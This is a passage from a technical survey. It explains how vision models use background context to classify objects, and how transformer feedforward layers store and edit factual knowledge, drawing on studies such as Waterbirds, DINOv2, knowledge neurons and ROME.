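If two classes have similar weights, the classifier uses similar features as evidence for both, and $D_{ij}$ is small. The researchers computed this distance for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale, and averaged them.

Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 points, between the closest and the most distant pairings. Plain backgrounds also lowered accuracy, by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. When six of the models received only the background, they still classified the missing object correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, out of about a thousand possible classes.

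The steady decline depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like taxonomy or CLIP's text representations instead, the curves had different shapes. For some backgrounds, mostly human environments, accuracy also rose as the object became less related. The researchers suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

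### Objects as evidence for a scene

Networks also use the objects in a photograph to classify the kind of place it shows. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place. The labels named the places but not the objects in them.

To find out which parts of a photograph the network needed, the researchers removed one part at a time, always the one that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the answer wrong. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the simplified bedroom photographs, but the wall remained in only 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. A bookcase remained in 96 per cent of the simplified bookshop photographs.

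The researchers then asked online workers to name the theme of the 60 image regions that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected a kind of object. Six of these units responded to lamps, each to a different type. The labels are based only on each unit's strongest responses.

The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for identifying a place (0.84) than with how common it was in photographs of places (0.54). Training therefore seems to have favoured informative objects over merely common ones. This agrees with the experiment on striped patches, where a network did not learn common features that carried no information about the labels.

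### Concepts that are active away from the object

In a vision transformer, attention can copy information about an object to patches elsewhere in the image. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an odd result of this in DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, with 32,000 features that they call concepts. They then calculated how much each concept contributed to a linear classifier that names the object in an image.

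For many classes, one of the most important concepts was active on patches all around the object but not on the object itself. When the researchers removed the object and left the background, the concept became inactive, so it was not simply a background detector. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. An Elsewhere concept for rabbits, for example, marks a patch as not being part of a rabbit, but only if there is a rabbit somewhere in the picture.

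Two common kinds of heat map disagree about where an Elsewhere concept is. A token map shows the concept's activation $z_p(x)$ at each patch $p$ of the image $x$. A causal map shows what happens when the experimenter masks a region $q$. In simplified form, it plots

$$\Delta_q = \sum_p z_p(x) - \sum_p z_p(x_{\text{without } q})$$

For the rabbit concept, the token map highlights the background and the causal map highlights the rabbit. Both maps are accurate because the model holds the concept in the background patches but computes it from the rabbit's pixels.

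Someone who saw only the token map might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings, so heat maps of this kind can exaggerate a network's reliance on context. Background-swapping tests avoid this problem because they change the pixels. Fel and colleagues give examples of Elsewhere concepts but do not count how many classes have one. Their importance scores describe a classifier added to DINOv2, so it is unclear how much DINOv2 itself depends on these concepts.

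### Register tokens and the halo around objects

Large vision transformers also sometimes seem to use background patches to store information about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) reviews evidence that a few patches, usually in uninformative areas, develop vectors much longer than the rest. These vectors lose most of the detail about their own patch, but a classifier given only one of them can identify the whole image unusually well.

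Register tokens give the model a separate place for that information. They are extra vectors that engineers add to the input and that don't correspond to any patch. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts for properties such as lighting and motion blur that were active only in DINOv2's registers.

Registers turn out to matter for measuring how far an object's influence spreads. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, ran 900 photographs through four versions of DINOv2, first whole and then as crops. They lined up the crops with the patch grid, so that a patch kept exactly the same pixels and only its surroundings and its position in the grid changed. For each background patch, they calculated

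$$s = 1 - \cos(f_{\text{full}}, f_{\text{crop}})$$

where $f$ is the patch's vector after a given block. If the crop makes no difference, $s$ is 0.

In all four versions, background 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed more than background at least 64 pixels away. However, objects in these photographs tend to be near the centre, and a patch's position also affects how much it changes. Kumar and Jain therefore compared near and distant background at the same position in different photographs.

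| Version of DINOv2 | Extra change near objects, at the block where it is largest (%) | Extra change at the same image position, block 5 of 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no registers | 36 | 0 |
| Base, no registers | 32 | 1 |
| Small, with registers | 57 | 8 |
| Base, with registers | 67 | 20 |

Only the versions with registers kept a halo after this correction, and almost all of it was within 16 pixels of the object, little more than the width of one patch. Before the correction, the difference in these versions was largest in blocks 6 and 7 and had shrunk to 18 and 6 per cent by the last block. Untrained networks had no halo. DINOv2 may mix information about an object into the background beside it and later remove most of that information.

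Some of the halo may arise simply because patches 4 to 8 pixels from an object can contain a few of its pixels. Cropping also removes whatever lies outside the crop, whether or not that is the object. The result therefore shows that background near objects is more sensitive to its surroundings, but replacing the object itself would better test the object's influence. Kumar and Jain suspect, but have not tested, that the long vectors in versions without registers hide a similar halo. The halo probably differs from the Elsewhere concepts, since those cover much more of the background.

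### Local and global features in CLIP

Ro and colleagues used shifted crops to sort CLIP's features into local and global ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final layer of three versions of CLIP. For each feature, they made two crops offset by one patch and compared where the feature was active in the area they shared. A local feature, such as one for fur, should stay on the same fur in both crops. If the activity moves to other patches, the feature must depend on the wider context.

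Their score is the average "earth mover's distance", the least movement needed to turn one map of activity into the other. By this measure, 15 to 32 per cent of the features were global, depending on the version. The researchers then removed each group of features and trained new linear classifiers on what was left.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy, all features (%) | Without global features (%) | Without local features (%) |
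|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| L/14, higher resolution | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Removing the global features slightly improved recognition in all three versions. Removing the local features worsened it in two versions and improved it in the third, so recognition does not always depend on local detail. When the task was to label every part of a scene, removing local features lowered the score by 38 to 55 per cent.

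These results are limited evidence of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. A local feature can still describe the background, as a feature for the texture of grass does. The researchers also trained new classifiers after each removal, so the accuracies measure what information was still available, which may differ from what CLIP normally uses.

### Do background-dependent networks still encode the object?

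When a network misclassifies an object on an unusual background, its hidden layers may have failed to represent the object, or they may represent it well while the last layer gives the background too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) distinguished between these possibilities using Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the standard training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land.

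The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on several versions of the images. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images that the network classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with land or water backgrounds (%) | Worst-group accuracy on plain grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
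| Background matches 95 per cent of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained on images where the background always matched the bird did very badly when the two conflicted. On plain grey backgrounds, it classified birds about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds, so its hidden layers must have represented the birds.

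The network in the bottom row could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds from these training images, yet adding backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 20.3 points, slightly more than the 19.9-point drop for the network in the second row. It may have struggled with unfamiliar clutter or used associations from ImageNet. A drop in accuracy on new backgrounds is therefore not enough to show that a network learned an association from a particular training set.

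Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to correct the problem without changing the hidden layers. They retrained the last layer from scratch on a small set of images in which every combination of bird type and background was equally common, so the background gave no information about the type of bird.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the best method that retrained the whole network. In a hair-colour task where blond men were rare in training, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. The hidden layers did not change, so they must already have contained the information that the new last layer used.

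One objection is that ResNet-50 had already learned about birds from ImageNet. The researchers therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit at the top and a second picture below. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the networks scored 0 per cent on mismatched pairs. Retraining the last layer still let them identify the second picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. Accuracy was much lower for photographs of cars or trucks, which are far harder to recognise than digits.

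### Limits of last-layer retraining

Retraining the last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a test with similar images in which digits perfectly predicted the labels of photographs. Retraining raised accuracy from 49.2 to 68.1 per cent, well below the 87.8 per cent of a baseline network. The network could still tell animals from vehicles 96.8 per cent of the time, so it mainly lacked the finer distinctions. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) improved worst-group accuracy by training the new classifier on features from every layer. This also suggests that useful information is lost before the last layer.

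Another difficulty is that a single unit can respond to both the object and its surroundings. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in its training data had a coloured patch beside them, while none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64 to 86 per cent, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 per cent. Some of the units the new last layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

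Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced much of this mixing to one step in convolutional networks. They used images that combine a digit and a photograph. They replaced one part at a time and measured how much the output changed:

$$\text{object share} = \frac{E_{\text{object}}}{E_{\text{object}} + E_{\text{digit}}}$$

The object's share was 69.9 per cent after ordinary training and 81.6 per cent after last-layer retraining. In the final convolutional layer, the same filter often responded to both object and digit, but at different positions. The network then averaged each filter's responses over the whole image, which blended the two. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with an attention step that could weight positions differently, and retrained it with the last layer, the share rose to 95.2 per cent, close to the 95.6 per cent of a network trained on images where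 the digit was useless.

Theoretical and experimental results differ on how often this mixing occurs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that small two-layer networks learned the misleading feature and the true one in separate groups of units, which is the ideal case for retraining. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks can fail to separate the two features, particularly when data are limited or the features are similarly complex.

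The choice of retraining data also matters. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found large gains when the new data were better balanced than the old, but little or no benefit when they were equally unbalanced, although earlier studies had reported that retraining helps even then. An engineer therefore needs examples that break the association, or a way to give more weight to the few that do.

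Vision transformers can also represent an object and still misclassify it. Bersch and colleagues used 75,000 composite images to study ViT-B/16, which classifies each image from a summary vector. In some errors, many patches favoured the correct class but the summary vector did not. The correct class was among the summary vector's top five answers in 98.7 per cent of these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the second-best answer, based partly on how close together that answer's supporting patches were, fixed 4,277 of these errors and spoiled 456 correct answers. The researchers chose the rule using the same images, so it might do less well on new ones. Such errors made up a minor part of the decline with distance, most of which came from images where few patches favoured the object.

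### Shortcut or sound inference?

Researchers often call reliance on the background a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training images but fails elsewhere. It can also be a reasonable use of evidence. Let $o$ be the bird's own appearance and $c$ its surroundings. If the two are independent once the type of bird is given, Bayes' rule for waterbirds ($W$) against landbirds ($L$) is

$$\log \frac{P(W \mid o, c)}{P(L \mid o, c)} = \log \frac{P(o \mid W)}{P(o \mid L)} + \log \frac{P(c \mid W)}{P(c \mid L)} + \log \frac{P(W)}{P(L)}$$

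In the standard Waterbirds training set, water appears behind 95 per cent of waterbirds and 5 per cent of landbirds, so a water background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. Suppose that a bird pictured against water has features that favour "landbird" by 10 to 1, and that both types are equally common. The combined odds are 19 to 10 in favour of "waterbird", a probability of 0.66. This is the best estimate for images made like the training set. If the backgrounds are random instead, they give no evidence about the type of bird, and the probability that this one is a landbird is 0.91.

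Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Bayes' rule has the same additive form, although this does not show that the network gives each part the right weight. Retraining the last layer to rely less on the background lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, with groups weighted by how common they were in training. Xiao and colleagues also found that training on random backgrounds made a network less accurate on ordinary photographs.

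Relying on an object's surroundings is most clearly a shortcut when the association comes from how people collected the data. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal markers specific to certain hospitals. Those markers don't help diagnose pneumonia at a hospital that uses different ones.

An easy cue can also interfere with learning about the object. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that, in a simple setting, an easier misleading feature makes the network learn the true feature more slowly. If training stops too early, the network will give too little weight to the evidence from the object, and its answers will be worse than those Bayes' rule would give, even on images like those in training.

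How much a network needs to learn about the object depends partly on the task. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that a probe sorting images into ten classes could often rely on grass or sky, while one sorting them into a thousand needed features such as wheels and wings. But training on finer classes does not eliminate reliance on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 classes instead of nine, the accuracy gap between images with matching and random backgrounds shrank by only 2.3 percentage points, to 13.3.

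In the same study, more accurate networks were better at identifying a class from the background alone, yet random backgrounds misled them less. We would expect this if they had learned to weigh evidence from the object and the background better. Bersch and colleagues found that all 35 models were less accurate on strange backgrounds. This could happen whether or not the models relied too much on the background, since an ideal observer trained on ordinary photographs would also make more mistakes there. To show that a network relies on the background too much, an experimenter has to compare the weight it gives the background with how well backgrounds predict the object where people will use the network.

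## How do feedforward layers store facts about the world?

Language models learn particular facts as well as general tendencies, such as that fish usually appear in water. For example, a model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the link between Ireland and Dublin must be in the model's weights. About two thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feedforward (MLP) layers, which is why much of the research on stored facts has looked there.

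### Keys and values

Each hidden unit in an MLP layer has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The key is a row of the first weight matrix and determines when the unit is active. The value is the column of the second matrix that the unit adds to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that the key detects a pattern in the text and the value raises the probability of the words that tend to follow that pattern.

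They tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 hidden units in each MLP layer. They picked ten units per layer at random. For each unit, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings.

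In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. For example, one unit in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns based on topic or meaning became more common from layer 10 onwards. One unit in these layers responded to text about television shows, and another to text that ended partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

This was a lenient test, because a pattern counted if it appeared in as few as three of 25 examples, and a unit could have several unrelated patterns. Ye and colleagues found no clear pattern for most of the neurons they examined in a newer model. Many newer models also use a different MLP design, in which each unit compares the input with two sets of weights and multiplies the results, so it is most active when both match.

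To test the values, Geva and colleagues converted each one into a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(v_i E)$$

where $E$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores. They then checked whether the value's most probable word was the one that came next in the training example that activated the unit most. In the first ten layers it almost never was. In later layers, the two agreed for up to 3.5 per cent of units, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. This is far above chance, but it still leaves more than 96 per cent of values whose top word was a different one. One possible explanation for the early layers is that they represent words in a different way from the final layer, so $E$ does not apply to them.

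A single unit rarely determines what a layer predicts. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's units, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. When it did match one, it was often a very common word, such as "the" or "of". An MLP layer's top word can differ from that of every value because the layer adds up hundreds of partly matching entries, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns one entry at a time.

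### Units for properties of speech

The key-value reading also applies to models that process sound. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for MLP units that respond to phones (the individual sounds of speech), pitch, or the speaker's gender. They mainly studied MelHuBERT, a transformer trained on 960 hours of unlabeled speech.

For each short slice of a recording, a unit counted as active if its activation was in the top 1 per cent. The female group contained units that were active more often than chance for at least 80 per cent of phones spoken by women and did not pass the same test for men. The male group was defined in the same way, with the sexes reversed.

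The researchers then took a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers and set the values of one group's units to zero.

| Values removed | Rise in error rate for male speakers (points) | Rise in error rate for female speakers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Male group | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Female group | 4.1 | 18.6 |

Each removal mainly harmed recognition of the matching speakers. In another test, Lin and colleagues deleted about 80 per cent of the original model's units. Performance fell less when they kept the units for phones, gender and pitch than when they kept those with the largest weights.

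Gender and pitch shared many units, and some of the "gender" units may just detect pitch, since men's voices are usually lower than women's. Even so, the results suggest that the MLP layers of a perceptual model store learned categories much as a language model's do. A key responds to a pattern of sound, and its value adds information that later layers use to recognise the voice.

### Adding facts together in one matrix

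If hundreds of units contribute to each prediction, a fact may be spread across many weights instead of belonging to one unit. An old model of memory, called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, shows how a single matrix can hold several facts at once:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$$

Here $k_j$ is a vector for the subject of a fact, such as Ireland, and $v_j$ is a vector for the answer, such as Dublin. The word "key" now refers to a whole input and no longer to the weights of one hidden unit. To recall a fact, the network multiplies the matrix by a query $q$:

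$$Wq = \sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j$$

The layer sums its stored values, weighting each in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. The network then outputs the answer whose vector best matches this sum.

Suppose a matrix stores three facts with keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ that are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

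| Query | Score of $v_1$ | Score of $v_2$ | Score of $v_3$ | Margin | Margin with squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The matrix gives the right answer each time, but the third key overlaps with the other two, so their facts interfere with one another, which researchers call cross-talk. Squaring the overlaps leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks the partial matches from 0.6 to 0.36 and from 0.8 to 0.64, which widens the margins.

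Squaring doesn't change any answers in this small example, but it can when many facts share an answer. Suppose the key for Bruges has an overlap of 0.1 with each of the keys for 20 French towns, and the matrix links those towns to France. A query for Bruges gives Belgium a score of 1 and France a score of $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, so the answer is wrong. With squared overlaps, France scores $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$.

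An MLP layer can square the overlap between two inputs, which a matrix alone cannot do. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each hidden unit multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. The overlap between the hidden activations for two inputs is, on average, the square of the overlap between the inputs, and it gets closer to that square as the number of hidden units grows. The second matrix can then store the facts with the Hebbian rule, using the hidden activations as keys.

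Garcia and colleagues proved that one can rewrite any MLP layer as a Hebbian memory of its own outputs after rescaling its hidden activations, given enough varied examples. The proof provides a way to analyse a layer, but it also covers untrained layers, so it is not evidence that training stores facts by following a Hebbian rule.

### How many facts fit

A counting argument limits how many facts any network can store. Suppose there are $F$ subjects, each of which could have any of $F$ answers. That makes $F^F$ possible sets of facts. A network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, so to be able to store any of those sets it needs

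$$bW \ge F \log_2 F$$

For 1,024 facts, this comes to 10,240 bits. If each parameter can hold 2 bits, the network needs at least 5,120 parameters.

Garcia and colleagues' construction grows at the same rate. If the keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, its smallest margin is at least about

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units, $d$ is the size of the input vector and $C$ is a constant. The 1 comes from the right fact, and the other term is a limit on the cross-talk. The number of parameters is proportional to $md$, so the margin stays positive as long as the parameters increase in line with $F \log F$. Put the other way round, $W$ parameters can store on the order of $W / \log W$ facts. If the keys or values are crowded together, the same number of facts takes more parameters.

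The researchers' best constructed layers still needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same facts. They also tried a version of the construction on input and output vectors taken from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. As the number of stored pairs rose from 512 to 16,384, the number of parameters needed again grew roughly as predicted. This shows that the method works on realistic vectors, but not that Qwen stores its facts this way.

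Other researchers have measured how much whole language models can store. One method is to train a model on biographies of invented people whose details are random, so the experimenter knows exactly how much information the text contains. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), each person's details contain about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, based on invented facts, of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store the details of about 42 million such people.

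According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, while rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Many facts in ordinary text are rare, so real models probably store less than they could.

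In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) gave a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could predict the training data only by memorising it. Memorising random sequences is a different task from learning facts from sentences, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

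The figure is similar for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per adapter parameter for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignores sequences that the adapter only partly learned.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. These figures are for the whole model, so we cannot tell from them which layers hold the facts.

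### Why recall needs a margin

In a transformer, an MLP layer seldom receives a query that exactly matches a stored key. Attention heads collect information about the subject from the surrounding words, along with some irrelevant information. In the three-fact example, suppose this noise moves the query from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.3, 0.9)$, halfway to the second key. The second and third answers then tie at 0.9, and any more noise in that direction makes the layer produce the wrong answer.

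Garcia and colleagues showed that a layer tolerates noise up to roughly its margin divided by how quickly its output can change with the input. Widening the margin therefore helps only if the output's sensitivity grows by a smaller factor. For example, squaring the overlaps does not move the tie at $(0.3, 0.9)$.

Researchers tested the effect of noise by building single-layer transformers and giving them sequences in which one key appeared among meaningless tokens. Each transformer had to recall the matching answer from an MLP layer holding 2,048 facts. When tested alone with clean keys, the MLP layer recalled every fact as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the complete transformer made mistakes until the margin was clearly larger. Adding more meaningless tokens made the queries noisier.

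In another experiment, an MLP layer was trained only to rank the right answer first. It recalled all its facts when tested alone, but its accuracy fell to about 90 per cent inside a transformer. A layer trained to reproduce the answer's whole vector did not show this drop.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for individual units that express a particular fact, whereas the Hebbian model spreads each fact over a whole matrix. They studied BERT, which has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 units each, using 27,738 facts written as fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".

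Their method gradually raises a unit's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}_i$ and adds up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

A unit that responds to the wording of one prompt could also score highly, so the researchers wrote each fact in several ways and kept only units that scored highly for most versions. This left an average of 4.13 units per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 units on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

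Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to units chosen by how active they were had an effect of less than 2 per cent. The first set of units clearly influences the answer, but most of the probability remained when those units were set to zero, so the rest of the network must also contribute.

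Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. For each selected unit, they subtracted the vector for the old answer from the unit's value and added eight times the vector for the new one. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4 per cent. Making the same change to random units never produced the intended answer.

### Tracing and editing a fact

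In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought back the answer "Seattle".

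Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject as soon as the model has processed its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

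If so, changing one of those MLP layers should change the fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a Hebbian memory. It takes the hidden activations for the subject as the key $k_*$ and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then sets

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which directions keys usually take, and including it reduces the disturbance to other facts.

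Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of prompts for which the new answer became more probable than the original answer. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer, which is correct for those subjects, remained more probable.

| Method | Edited statement (%) | Rephrased statement (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
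|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than making no edit. Fine-tuning changed the intended fact but often also changed the answers for similar subjects. ROME largely avoided this side effect. After a ROME edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

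### Editing many facts at once

A single edit can still disturb other facts if their keys overlap. In the three-fact example, suppose ROME changes the third answer from $v_3$ to a new value $v_4$, at right angles to the others. A query for the first fact now gives 0.64 for the right answer and 0.6 for $v_4$, so the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. A query for the second fact gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.8 for $v_4$, so the wrong answer now scores higher. Large models have far more dimensions to keep keys apart, but the damage can build up over many edits.

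Garcia and colleagues measured this damage in a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books, with the facts in a separate MLP layer. They changed some of these facts and compared ROME with two methods meant for many edits: MEMIT, a successor to ROME, and AlphaEdit, which tries to restrict changes to directions that the other facts hardly use. Their own method, MLP swapping, trains a new MLP layer on the full revised list to replace the old one, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged. The score, where 1 is perfect, combines accuracy on the changed facts, on rephrased versions of them, and on the unchanged facts.

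| Facts changed (%) | MLP swapping | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.729 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.179 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With 10 per cent of the facts changed, ROME got 83 per cent of the changed facts right but only 0.1 per cent of the unchanged ones. MEMIT kept 99.5 per cent of the unchanged facts but made almost none of the changes. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact at a time rather than many at once.

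MLP swapping has an unfair advantage because it starts from a full list of the facts the layer should contain. It also relies on a transformer that the researchers built around a replaceable fact layer. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, whose MLP layers also do much more than recall facts. The experiment still shows that the rest of a transformer can use a new store of facts without retraining, as long as the new layer uses the same vectors for keys and answers.

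### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. If tracing locates a fact, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is strong.

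They measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Across 652 facts, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's usual layer for GPT-J, was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where engineers usually make edits.

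One weakness of this comparison is that ROME almost always worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

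They suggest that an edit can override a fact at a layer that doesn't store it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. But it weakens one argument for their account, because successfully editing a fact at a layer is not evidence that the fact was originally stored there. The tracing results still show which activations carry information about the fact in a normal forward pass.

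A fact may also be stored in several places. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) describes research that found several distinct sets of neurons storing the same fact.

### Objections to the idea of stored facts

Other researchers doubt that knowledge neurons store facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. The method identified many of the same neurons for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, while removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. The paper concludes that these neurons make common function words more likely, and that attention brings in the fact from elsewhere.

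This contradicts the original result, but the two tests differed. Dai and colleagues studied BERT and kept only the few neurons that several wordings of a fact had in common, which would remove some neurons that respond to almost any prompt. Twenty prompts are also a small sample. The replication does show a weakness in the scoring method, which measures how strongly a neuron influences an answer. A neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing anything specific to the fact.

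Attention layers may store some facts too. Garcia and colleagues tested transformers on the facts they had been trained with, and on new facts after swapping in an MLP layer that stored them. The transformers appeared to hold two to eight times as many facts in the first test as in the second. The researchers suggest that attention had memorised some of the original facts during training.

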